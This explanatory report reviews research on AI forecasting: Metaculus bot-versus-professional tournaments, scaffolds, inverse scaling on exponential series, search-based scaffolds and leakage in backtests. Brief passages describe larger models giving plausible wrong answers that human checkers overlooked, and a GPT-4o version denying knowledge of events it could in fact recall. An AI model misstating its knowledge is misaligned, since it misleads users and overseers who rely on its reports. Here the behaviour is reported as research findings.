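Metaculus's main comparison is between the combined forecast of all ten professionals and that of ten bots, using the median on yes/no questions. It picks the bots with the best total scores on questions that the professionals did not answer, so a bot can't be selected because of lucky answers to the shared questions.

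### The professionals' lead

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

On yes/no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is 0.3%.

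The bots made no visible progress over the first four seasons. Metaculus notes that their true score could have been −15 throughout, with the ups and downs due to chance. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025), which used two quarters of Metaculus data, also found that language models fell short of experts. By spring 2026 the bots had almost closed the gap.

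The summer result, which Wilson published on 1 December, has a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The interval in the table is derived from that p-value and is consistent with either team being six points better. The change since spring could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784), so it isn't evidence of further progress.

Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In summer, four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. This comparison somewhat favours the professionals, because they could read their colleagues' forecasts before finalising their own and the bots could not. Combining forecasts gives the bots some of the same benefit. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding many weaker bots reversed the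 gain, and all 274 summer bots together scored −12.1. Parity with the professionals therefore applies to a small team of the best bots, not to a typical bot.

A few surprising outcomes can also move these averages a lot. One question was whether a Metaculus bot would finish in the top 100 of a contest in early 2025. According to Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, the professionals knew that the bots ranked 277th and 299th at the time and gave it a 0.7% chance. The bots didn't find their current rank and gave it 81%. A bot did finish in the top 100, which was worth 475 head-to-head points to the bots, or nearly five points on the average of a 100-question season. In spring 2026 the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger.

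The type of question may matter too. In spring the bot team scored +3.5 on numeric questions and −2.5 on yes/no questions, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Bots also have a practical advantage on numeric questions, because a program can submit an exact probability curve while a person has to draw one on a screen. Some bot makers raised their scores without forecasting any better by putting all their probability on whole numbers. Metaculus changed the format of questions that allowed this when it found them.

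AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest of about fifty questions in which people and bots compete individually. A system from the forecasting company Preseen came third in spring 2026, and AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest as of 20 August. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, cautions that these results are closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests.

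### Model against scaffold

In the early seasons, simple bots running one of the strongest models available at the time were hard to beat. The best simple bot came 4th, 6th, 1st and 2nd in the first four tournaments. A simple bot running OpenAI's o1 won in early 2025, and Metaculus concluded that the model mattered more than the prompt or the scaffold. A simple bot running the older GPT-4o fell from 4th to 17th to 44th over three seasons as its rivals improved.

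The early results understate what scaffolds could do. Wilson and Bash point out that most entrants avoided o1 because of its cost, so hardly anyone had tried a good scaffold on the best model. One hobbyist came 8th using only GPT-4o and its smaller version, while the plain GPT-4o bot came 44th that season, second to last. A scaffold could therefore greatly improve a weak model's results, although most scaffolds did not compensate for a model's weakness.

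By fall 2025, 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey were using a frontier model. The best plain bot dropped to 14th of 134 that season and to 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus interprets this as a sign that scaffolds have improved and that they matter more once everyone has a strong model. Newer models may also have contributed to the spring drop. Nine of the ten best-placed survey respondents used GPT-5.4 for their final forecasts, but none of the twelve best plain bots did. Bot makers could switch models during the season, while Metaculus left its own bots unchanged.

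Contests outside the series give conflicting impressions of how much a scaffold can help a bot. In the spring 2026 Cup, Preseen came third, while a plain bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130. But in a 2025 contest run with Scott Alexander's blog, a scaffolded bot came 9th of 2,975 participants and a plain o1 bot came 11th, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*.

It is also unclear how much scaffolds helped close the gap with the professionals. The bot team gained about 19 points between the April–June 2025 and spring 2026 tournaments. Metaculus estimates that plain bots gain about 0.9 points a month from better models, or about 8 points over those nine months. Scaffolds may explain much of the remaining 11 points, but so may the move from cheap models to frontier ones, and both scores have wide margins of error.

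Giving the same model more computation improved its score by a surprisingly large amount. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, which lets a model work longer before it answers. All eight scored better at the higher setting. If the setting made no difference and the eight comparisons were independent, the chance of this result would be 1 in 256, but they are not fully independent because the models answered the same questions. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 at the higher setting and 4.6 at the standard one. That 6.7-point difference is within the range that Metaculus attributes to a good scaffold.

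Newer models didn't always forecast better. On Metaculus's leaderboard of plain models in June 2026, o3 scored 14.5 at its higher setting, slightly above the 13.4 of the later GPT-5.2. Among survey respondents who used a flagship model in spring, the model's release date correlated only weakly with the bot's score (0.14). General progress therefore seems to raise forecasting accuracy over a year or more, but not necessarily with each new release.

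The tournaments provide little evidence about targeted training, because most entrants rely on commercial models whose training is secret. Mantic, a company whose bot came fourth in spring, has trained an open model to forecast but may not have used it in the tournaments.

### Scaffolding measured in months

Metaculus based its estimate of nine months for a good scaffold on the fall 2025 tournament, in which the five best scaffolded bots running GPT-5 beat the plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. Dividing by the monthly gain from better models gives

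$$\frac{5}{0.9} \approx 5.6 \text{ months} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{11}{0.9} \approx 12.2 \text{ months}$$

The middle of the range, 8 points, corresponds to 8.9 months. Comparing bots that use the same model removes the largest confounding factor. But Metaculus chose the five bots after seeing their results, so their lead probably includes some luck. In spring, the 95% interval for a top-ten bot's average score was about 8.5 points wide, as large as the typical gain from scaffolding.

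The nine-month estimate also leaves out the benefit of a basic scaffold, because Metaculus's plain bots already search the news and combine five forecasts. It measures only how much an elaborate scaffold adds to that. ForecastBench's plain models neither search the news nor combine forecasts, so a scaffold might add more to them.

Opinions differ on whether the figure is still right. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that the figure was about nine months old and that several people in the field thought it understated the progress of scaffolded systems. Alexander gave no calculation for his November estimate of a six-month lag. At 0.9 points a month, that lag would be worth 5.4 points, near the bottom of Metaculus's range. The lag could shorten without scaffolds becoming less useful, because if models now gain 1.3 points a month, a scaffold worth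 8 points is only about six months ahead.

The same uncertainty affects predictions of when plain models will catch up with professionals. On the June leaderboard, which sets GPT-4o's level at 0, the professionals scored 36 and the best plain model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 19.5. Metaculus extends the trend in a straight line and expects plain models to pass the professionals around June 2027. Alexander expects them to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026.

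### What the bot makers reported

Metaculus surveys its entrants to learn which scaffold features help. In fall 2025, 39 entrants responded, 29 of them prize winners. Bots that used more research sources tended to score higher, and winners made about 28 calls to a language model per question, compared with 7 for the others. Among the winners, those who capped their forecasts or explicitly calculated base rates (how often similar events have happened before) also did better.

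A plausible reason for capping forecasts (keeping them within fixed limits) is that, under a logarithmic score, one misread question can cancel the gains from hundreds of confident correct answers. Moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.9 points if the event happens and loses 230 if it doesn't.

The spring 2026 survey asked about the same habits, and Metaculus correlated them with the scores of up to 42 bots.

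| Habit | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026, correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| More research sources | correlation 0.42 | 0.19 |
| More model calls per question | winners 28, others 7 | 0.20 |
| Capping forecasts | correlation 0.48, winners only | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates | correlation 0.38, winners only | 0.02 |

The links with capping and base rates disappeared. This suggests that chance played a part in the earlier results, though the comparison isn't exact because the fall correlations for those two habits covered only winners. With 33 features tested in spring, one or two would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Four did, but none remained significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest correlation with score, at 0.42.

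The surveys also overrepresent winners, who had to respond to receive their prizes. Of the spring respondents Metaculus analysed, 62% had won a prize, compared with 28% of all participating bot owners. Because bad bots are underrepresented, a habit that separates them from good ones could look unimportant. Entrants with more money may also make more calls and choose better models, which would make the calls look more useful than they are.

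Some of the differences between bots' scores come from the reliability of their software rather than the quality of their judgement. The maker of nostreambot, a successful bot with public code, traced a loss of 80 points on one question to a units error, and a loss of about 150 points to ten questions that the bot missed. Metaculus separately tested recalibrating the bots' forecasts afterwards and found a small but statistically significant improvement.

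### Better prompts for weaker models

Prompts are the easiest part of a scaffold to change, and Metaculus tested whether a better prompt could make up for a weaker model. In June 2025, Wilson used a program that automatically searches for prompts that improve a model's forecasts. The resulting prompts significantly improved the forecasts of GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, and moderately improved those of GPT-4.1, but did not improve those of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Prompts written for one model also seemed to work better on other models from the same company than on competitors' models.

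The gain for GPT-4.1 did not carry over to the fall tournament. Over about 350 questions, it averaged 2.8 points per question with the optimised prompt and 4.7 with the ordinary one. The program had selected prompts whose forecasts came close to the Metaculus community's, not prompts that best predicted outcomes. Metaculus suggests, among other untested explanations, that some community forecasts may have been out of date.

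Metaculus's *FutureEval* concludes from these experiments that prompting alone cannot raise a weaker model to frontier level. The spring 2026 results suggest that this conclusion is too absolute. A GPT-4.1 bot with an optimised prompt came 7th of Metaculus's 65 bots with 6.8 points, slightly ahead of GPT-5.2 at its standard setting. The bot was 4.5 points behind the leader, GPT-5.1 at its higher setting, but their 95% intervals overlapped.

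## Forecasts that get worse as models become more capable

More capable models usually forecast better on yes-or-no questions about real events. But in May 2026, Merrill and colleagues reported that more capable models can do worse at forecasting a quantity that grows faster and faster and may then collapse, such as the number of cases in an epidemic. Researchers call this *inverse scaling*. Several earlier examples of inverse scaling disappeared when someone tested a larger model, so a new one needs careful checking.

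### Earlier cases

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. It drew 99 entries, 11 of which won prizes. One winning task, Hindsight Neglect, tested judgement directly. The prompt showed several bets in which the good ones won and the bad ones lost, then asked about a bet whose result did not match its expected value. Larger models were more likely to judge it by the result. The paper proposes four causes for such declines. Larger models may repeat memorised text instead of following the prompt, imitate faults in their training text, do an easier task that resembles the real one, or pick up a misleading pattern from the examples.

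Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest PaLM model had used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Performance still declined steadily on only four tasks. On six, including Hindsight Neglect, it fell and then rose again, and on one it simply rose. Adding a single solved example to the prompt ended the steady decline on the remaining four. On several tasks, larger models did better than smaller ones once the models were asked to reason step by step. But the largest model was often still no better than the smallest. On one task in the contest, performance had risen at first and then fallen.

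Current reasoning models work step by step by default, so the contest results are a poor guide to how they would do on these tasks. Extrapolating a trend to larger models is still difficult.

Models can also become more likely to answer when they should decline. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that early models often avoided hard questions, while larger and more heavily post-trained ones more often gave plausible wrong answers, including errors that human checkers overlooked. In a supplement, Zhou and colleagues collected examples of the same problems from newer models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these are anecdotes, not a new measurement. The finding is consistent with training that encourages guessing by rewarding correct answers. The problem doesn't always worsen with size, since o3 stated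 much lower confidence on Humanity's Last Exam than the older o1 did.

### Forecasting a strategy game

Merrill and colleagues first found their reversal in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilisations build cities, trade and fight. For each game, they gave the models a report of about 350 lines on every civilisation's history and state as of turn 60. The models then forecast six quantities at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270. For each forecast, they gave five percentiles, from the 10th (a value that the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below) to the 90th. The researchers used CRPS to score the forecasts against what happened in the rest of the game.

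No model could have seen these games in training. In June 2026, Lee and colleagues, who describe the benchmark in more detail, asked nine models about the state of the game at turn 60 itself. The models made almost no mistakes, so misreading the reports does not explain the forecasting errors.

At turn 90, more capable models forecast better, with a rank correlation of +0.67 between accuracy and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) across 28 models. The correlation fell as the horizon lengthened, reaching −0.42 at turn 270 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). On yes-or-no questions about the same games, the correlation was +0.45. Still, the nine models that Lee and colleagues examined most closely had an average Brier score of 0.264 on these questions at turn 270, slightly worse than always answering 50%.

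The reversal came from quantities that can fall.

| Quantity | Can it fall? | Correlation with capability, turn 270 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Yes, by over 40% from its peak in 91% of cases | −0.46 |
| Territory | Yes | −0.36 |
| Population | Yes | −0.12 |
| Number of cities | Yes | −0.10 |
| Overall score | Protected from sustained decline | +0.12 |
| Number of technologies | Never | +0.22 |

Only the treasury result is statistically significant by itself. For the four quantities that can fall, the combined correlation was −0.50, but without the treasury it was −0.26 (p = 0.18). There were about 330 questions per horizon, but they cover fewer independent events than that, because Lee and colleagues list only 11 games and one war can change the answers to many questions about the same game. The published interval accounts for the choice of models but not the choice of games, so it understates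 the uncertainty.

### Simulated epidemics and a straight-line control

A strategy game differs from an ordinary forecasting problem in many ways, so Merrill and colleagues looked for the cause in simpler data. They simulated 50 epidemics with the standard SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Cases grow exponentially until a public-health measure cuts transmission by 30% to 70%, and then they decline. The AI models received 60 days of numbers from the rising phase, with no indication of what they represented, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models did worse at every horizon, and the correlation between capability and performance was −0.62 at the longest (95% interval −0.83 to −0.26).

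The control series grew in a straight line and then dropped in the same way. The correlation there was +0.61 (+0.30 to +0.82), and it was +0.70 when the old trend never resumed after the drop, so a drop alone doesn't produce the reversal.

The two cases differ so much because wrongly extending a trend produces a far larger error when growth is exponential. If a series rises by 5 a day, a forecaster who wrongly continues the trend for 210 days ends up 1,050 too high. If it rises by 5% a day, the same mistake multiplies the starting value by about 28,000. The simulated populations had at most a million people, but a forecaster could not infer that limit from the unlabelled numbers.

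Merrill and colleagues didn't test models on accelerating growth that continues without a break. They argue that they would learn little from such a test, but it would show whether stronger models gain more when growth continues than they lose when it stops. Users need to know this because they can't tell in advance whether growth will continue.

### Measles, COVID-19, house prices and inflation

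Merrill and colleagues then gave the models historical data, again without labels.

| Data | Series | Horizon | Correlation with capability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US measles, 1928–1962 | 1,339 | 16 weeks | −0.42 | −0.70 to −0.03 |
| COVID-19 cases | 60 countries | 1–7 months | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| US house prices from the end of 2005 | 19 cities | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
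| Consumer prices in hyperinflations | 12 episodes | 12–48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |

The measles data provide the strongest real-world evidence. For the other three datasets, the researchers picked periods when they knew the growth trend had broken. A forecaster who expects growth to continue will look bad on such a sample even if that expectation is usually right. For measles, they used every pre-vaccine season that met basic data quality and size conditions, whether the outbreak was mild or severe. They gave the models 12 weeks of rising cases. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64), no better at about eight weeks, and worse from 12 weeks on.

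Influenza data provided a test of the explanation, because the reversal should have appeared there too if disease data in general misled strong models. In 50 series of modern US surveillance data, the correlation was +0.14, which is compatible with no relation. Merrill and colleagues attribute this to slower growth, since even the most explosive historical flu epidemics exceeded the expected level only about threefold. The historical flu data gave a correlation of +0.22, but this is weak evidence because only seven models were tested.

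### Why a high upper estimate is expensive

Merrill and colleagues traced the reversal to the 90th percentile. Stronger models recognise accelerating growth and raise their upper estimates to allow for more of it, while their 10th percentile hardly moves relative to calibration. To see what this costs, consider the *quantile loss*, which scores one stated percentile $q$ at level $\tau$ against the outcome $y$:

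$$L_\tau(q, y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

CRPS is twice the average of this loss over all levels from 0 to 1.

Suppose two models, A and B, forecast weekly cases four months ahead. Both give a 30% chance of more than 1,000 cases, but A's 90th percentile is 2,000 and B's is 50,000. The epidemic dies down to 300 cases a week. A's loss on the 90th percentile is $0.1 \times (2{,}000 - 300) = 170$, and B's is $0.1 \times (50{,}000 - 300) = 4{,}970$. On the yes-or-no question of whether there will be more than 1,000 cases, both have a Brier score of $0.3^2 = 0.09$, because that score doesn't reflect whether a model thought 50,000 cases were possible or almost impossible.

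A high estimate isn't always a mistake. If the outcome had been 60,000, A's loss would have been 52,200 and B's only 9,000. B's loss is 4,800 higher than A's when the epidemic dies down and 43,200 lower when it explodes. If these were the only two possible outcomes, B's estimate would be better whenever the chance of an explosion exceeded 10%, which is the right threshold for a 90th percentile.

The same split between scores appeared in the real forecasts. Merrill and colleagues used the percentiles that models had stated for the four game quantities to calculate the implied probability that each outcome would exceed a typical value. These forecasts improved with capability when scored as yes-or-no forecasts (+0.50), but the same answers got worse when scored with CRPS (−0.51). The researchers therefore recommend that benchmarks use CRPS or the log score, or also test yes-or-no forecasts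 at high thresholds.

Stronger models gave wider distributions than weaker models, and their 90th percentiles were better calibrated, so they were not more overconfident. For the measles data at 16 weeks, outcomes should have fallen below the stated 90th percentile 90% of the time, but averaged across models, they did so only 21% of the time. The usual error was to expect too few cases, and stronger models made it somewhat less often.

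These figures fit poorly with part of the researchers' explanation, which is that the penalty for a high upper estimate builds up over the many ordinary seasons in which cases stay low. Raising a 90th percentile estimate worsens the score only when the outcome falls below it, which happened less than half the time for measles. A minority of very large overestimates must have outweighed the more frequent underestimates.

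### Telling the model what it is forecasting

People who ask for a forecast normally say what the numbers represent. Merrill and colleagues tested whether this helps and found that it depended on the subject.

Naming the country and the starting date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39 for COVID-19. For house prices, the correlation rose by 0.86, to slightly above zero. It rose by 0.36 for measles and 0.24 for the simulated epidemics, and did not change for hyperinflation. A vaguer warning that the trend might not continue helped only with house prices.

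Part of the improvement may come from memory. A model that knows it is looking at Italian COVID-19 cases from a given date may recall the actual curve, and it may also recall American house prices after 2005. Recall is less likely to affect the measles test, because one version of the prompt mentioned only a communicable disease, without its name, place or year. Adding that sentence raised the correlation from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks, but only from −0.49 to −0.39 at 12 weeks.

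The hyperinflation result is odd because the models could describe the history accurately. The researchers asked four models what had been happening to the economy in each of the 12 episodes, and the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the four, identified all 12. The two misses were both about Indonesia in 1993–1997, and those answers correctly described a boom, because the currency collapsed only at the end of that period.

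When forecasting Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that hyperinflation "could also stabilize" through a currency reform, but it still followed the trend and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high. It failed to turn available knowledge into a number, as models also do when their stated confidence doesn't match their internal signals of accuracy. Greater general knowledge would not obviously fix this.

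### Size and post-training in Llama 3.1

To separate the effects of size and post-training, Merrill and colleagues had four versions of Llama 3.1 continue the same 100 simulated epidemics and 100 straight-line series, ten times each. The prompt contained only the past numbers, because base models don't reliably follow instructions to state percentiles. The table gives the CRPS at 210 days. The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme series at both ends.

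| Model | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Straight line, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 190 | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70 billion, post-trained | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405 billion, base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405 billion, post-trained | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 |

Larger model size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the two together made them much worse than either did alone. In the smaller model, post-training barely changed the error on the typical series but increased it at least tenfold in 41% of series. In the larger model, post-training increased the error at least tenfold in 63% of series, and the error on the typical series also rose sharply. These effects did not appear in forecasts 16 days ahead, where no epidemic series had a tenfold increase. On straight-line data, the larger models did at least as well as the smaller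 ones.

An error of 10¹⁶ in a population of at most a million people means the model kept multiplying the number of infections long after there was nobody left to infect. Post-training might cause this by making a model favour the most likely continuation. If the most likely next number always continues the trend, a model that nearly always picks it will almost never generate a turning point, even if it assigns a small chance to a turning point each day. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

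This is the only part of the study that varies size and training directly. It tests only one model family, and its other main weakness is that people rarely give a post-trained assistant a bare list of numbers.

### How well the claim holds across companies

In the other experiments, capability varied only because companies had released different models, so Merrill and colleagues checked whether differences between companies could explain the result in the game. Controlling for each model's developer strengthened the correlation on the four quantities that can fall, from −0.51 to −0.76. Among ten OpenAI models, it was −0.80. The correlation stayed negative whichever company they left out.

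The measles result is more fragile. Its correlation was −0.40 in this check, but it shrank to −0.20 without the three Mistral models, which could easily be due to chance. Those three had middling capability scores and were among the best forecasters of measles, with an average CRPS of around 400 cases, while several models with higher capability scores averaged over 100,000.

Lack of reasoning time does not seem to explain the reversal. In the game, the correlation was −0.56 among the 11 models that reasoned by default. In the epidemic and historical tests, the researchers set nearly all the models to minimal reasoning. But when they let three of the strongest models reason for longer about measles, errors at 16 and 20 weeks hardly changed.

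### Would a logarithmic scale change the sign?

The averages above 100,000 point to a different weakness. CRPS is in the units of the data, so one very bad forecast can dominate a model's average. With 1,339 measles series, an error of 134 million on one series adds 100,000 to the average. Comparing models by rank keeps one bad model from dominating the correlation, but one bad series can still put a model in last place.

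Scoring the logarithm of the outcome would limit this. In the example above, B's quantile loss was 29 times A's. On a log scale, the losses are $0.1 \times \ln(2{,}000/300) \approx 0.19$ for A and $0.1 \times \ln(50{,}000/300) \approx 0.51$ for B, so B's loss is less than three times A's. The score would still be proper, because taking logarithms preserves the order of outcomes and therefore the percentiles.

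The published results suggest that the measles correlation could change sign if forecasts were scored on a log scale. Merrill and colleagues converted the forecasts at 16 weeks into yes-or-no forecasts at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of outcomes. Stronger models did better at all nine, with correlations between +0.28 and +0.55. CRPS adds up the Brier score over every threshold, so stronger models' worse CRPS must come mainly from thresholds higher than nearly all real outcomes. On the ordinary scale, the range from 2,000 to 50,000 cases counts 24 times as much as the range from 20 to 2,000, but on a log scale it counts for less.

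None of the study's checks settles the matter. For hyperinflation, the researchers divided each error by the typical size of the series, and the correlation stayed negative. They also put the game quantities on a common scale, which gave a correlation of −0.49 for the four that can fall. Both steps stop series with large numbers from dominating series with small ones, but a huge overshoot within one series remains huge. In the Llama comparison, they took the logarithm of the finished scores and again found that model size and post-training compounded each other. That is different from scoring the forecasts themselves on a log scale, and it covers only four models. The Llama result would probably hold under log scoring anyway, because post-training raised even the larger model's median error about 34-fold.

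The right scale for measuring forecast errors depends on the decision. Absolute errors matter to a health service that buys beds or vaccines in proportion to the forecast, and an adviser who occasionally predicts a thousand times too many patients is dangerous. Someone who wants to know whether cases will double or halve should care about ratios, and the study does not show that stronger models are worse for that purpose.

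### A second test by the same team

The closest thing to a replication so far gave the opposite result in the game. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind the May paper, tested 24 models on new games. More capable models made better forecasts of numerical quantities, with a correlation of +0.59. The correlation was positive at every horizon up to turn 210, where it had been −0.36 in the May paper.

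In the November test, the researchers replayed each game 1,000 times from turn 60 and compared forecasts with the whole range of outcomes. This was an important improvement, because one unlucky war could no longer decide the result. The test also included newer models, with ECI scores up to 162.5, compared with a maximum of 155 in May.

However, the questions had also changed. The new set had no treasury forecasts, which had produced the strongest reversal in May. Only 45 of its 300 numerical questions were about a civilisation's population, cities or territory, the other quantities that can fall. Most of the rest were about running totals, such as technologies discovered or cities captured, which can only rise. The May results would also lead us to expect stronger models to do better on such totals. The new test also stopped at turn 210, whereas the older one continued to turn 270. The new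 results therefore show that the reversal is not a general feature of long-range numerical forecasts, but they leave open whether it still occurs for quantities that can fall.

In both tests, too many outcomes fell outside the models' ranges. The forecasts were too high for quantities that collapsed and too low for those that surged. For the treasury, about half the outcomes at the longest horizons in the earlier games fell below the stated 10th percentile. In the November games, 56% of outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the 75th percentile, when only 25% should have. Lee and colleagues found the same error in the old measles data, where 82% of outcomes at 20 weeks exceeded the 75th percentile.

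Simulated epidemics also gave opposite signs, −0.62 in May and +0.75 in November, probably because the prompts differed. The November prompts named the SIR model, gave the population of 5,000, the transmission rate and the average length of an infection, and asked for forecasts only 20 or 40 days ahead. An AI model could work out when the epidemic would run short of people to infect, and stronger models did so better. Even then, only 7 of the 24 beat simply putting the prompt's numbers into the SIR equations. In the strategy game, no model beat a forecast based on how much the same quantities had changed in other games. That forecast had an error of 0.07 on the benchmark's scale, compared with 0.40 for the best model.

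## Experiments that add search, ensembles and recalibration to a fixed model

Researchers measure what a scaffold adds by keeping one model's weights fixed and changing one part of the scaffold at a time. Most forecasting systems search for news, reason about it, combine several forecasts and sometimes adjust the final number, in that order.

### From one search to many

Early systems worked from a fixed set of articles. In 2022, Zou and colleagues published Autocast, a benchmark that paired real tournament questions with an archive of dated news. The models of the time fell far short of human experts, according to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, Halawi and colleagues added retrieval and reasoning and came close to the combined forecast of a human crowd. Their system used *one-shot search*, in which the model writes a few queries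 and a program adds the articles it finds to the prompt. The model can't search again based on what it reads.

In *agentic search*, the model decides what to look up and can base each query on earlier results. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a study for the investment firm Bridgewater, compared the two methods on ForecastBench questions. It used two commercial search services, labelled A and B.

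| Search | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1230 |
| Service B, one-shot | 0.1217 |
| Service B, agentic | 0.1182 |
| Service A, one-shot | 0.1174 |
| Service A, agentic | 0.1140 |

Agentic search improved the score by about 0.0034 with either service, and using the better service improved it by slightly more. One-shot search with service B was barely better than no search, which may help explain why Karger and colleagues found no benefit from news articles in 2024.

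Search can also seem less useful when the model has market prices, because a price already reflects much of the news. On 76 market questions, agentic search improved the model's Brier score from 0.116 to 0.085. Giving the model the market price instead improved it to 0.103, about 42% of the gain from search. With both, the model scored 0.075.

Search mattered far more in a live test in August 2025. On 64 prediction markets that closed within eleven days, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so without search the system was often confidently wrong. The sample is small, and the effect may be smaller on questions that take longer to resolve. On 1,750 markets that were still open, search also brought the forecasts closer to the market price.

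Cassi AI's scaffold on ForecastBench searches for answers to sub-questions and discards irrelevant or outdated results before any model makes a forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi kept this design between January and July 2026 but improved how the system gathers and organises information. The rankings measure the whole system, so they don't show which of these steps matter.

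### Updating a written belief

An agent that searches many times accumulates pages of results, and important evidence can get lost among them. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) addresses this by having the model keep a short written summary of its current view. The summary contains a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. At each of up to ten steps, the model updates the summary and chooses an action, such as running a search, opening a page or submitting its forecast. Murphy calls the system the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF).

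One of his examples asks whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the model started at 50% and dropped to 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% after finding that President Trump had signed an executive order and that Google Maps had changed its label. The estimate stayed there for seven more steps. Just before submitting, the model inferred from earlier clues that WorldAtlas uses static map images, which take a long time to update, and lowered its forecast to 28%. The name did not appear in time. The other four runs missed this, and the average of all five forecasts was 57%.

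Murphy tested the effect of the summary by running the same search agent with and without it on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025. The summary raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, mainly on market questions. GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.4 points, which could be chance. The summary also made repeated runs on market questions agree much more closely for the Gemini models, but not for GPT-5.4. A scaffold that helps one strong model may therefore not help another.

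The method is only loosely Bayesian, because the model simply writes down a new probability. Murphy also tried a stricter method, in which a model rated how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, and a program combined the ratings using Bayes' rule. On 80 questions, the best variant of this stricter method scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, compared with 70.4 for BLF.

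BLF scored 73.3 on the full set, ahead of Cassi's 70.8. But Cassi submitted its forecasts live in 2025, while Murphy ran BLF afterwards with a newer model, so the scaffold is not the only difference between them.

### How a backtest can reveal the answer

Murphy's test is a backtest, as are most published tests of scaffolds. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains how information from after the forecast date can get into such tests.

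The way questions are selected can reveal their answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 collects only questions that have already resolved, including one from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's dataset had resolved early in this way. On another dataset, whose questions came from news reports written after the events, even weak classifiers answered over 80% correctly by exploiting shortcuts.

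Search engines leak information too, because websites update old pages without changing their dates. One search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page about a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. More subtly, today's search engines rank old pages by what later became important. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned results about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until 2021.

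A model's stated knowledge cutoff is also unreliable. One version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and normally denied any knowledge of later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the date and place of a Biden–Xi meeting that month, though it could have guessed these from earlier reports. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't solve the problem, because models can't reliably tell when they learned something.

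Even a faint memory of the outcome can improve a model's score a lot. Suppose the model would forecast 40% without that memory, and the event happens. Its squared error would be 0.36. If a trace of memory moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that moving a forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the outcome reduces its squared error by a fraction $w(2-w)$.

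Researchers often check for leaked answers by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tested this check on five leading models, using only ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. No model could have memorised the answers, yet four of the five did significantly better on the older questions, which the check would treat as a leak. This is probably because a model legitimately knows more about the period close to its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that researchers can't distinguish such knowledge from leaked answers using scores alone. They need further evidence, such as a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, or a comparable model that cannot have seen the answers.

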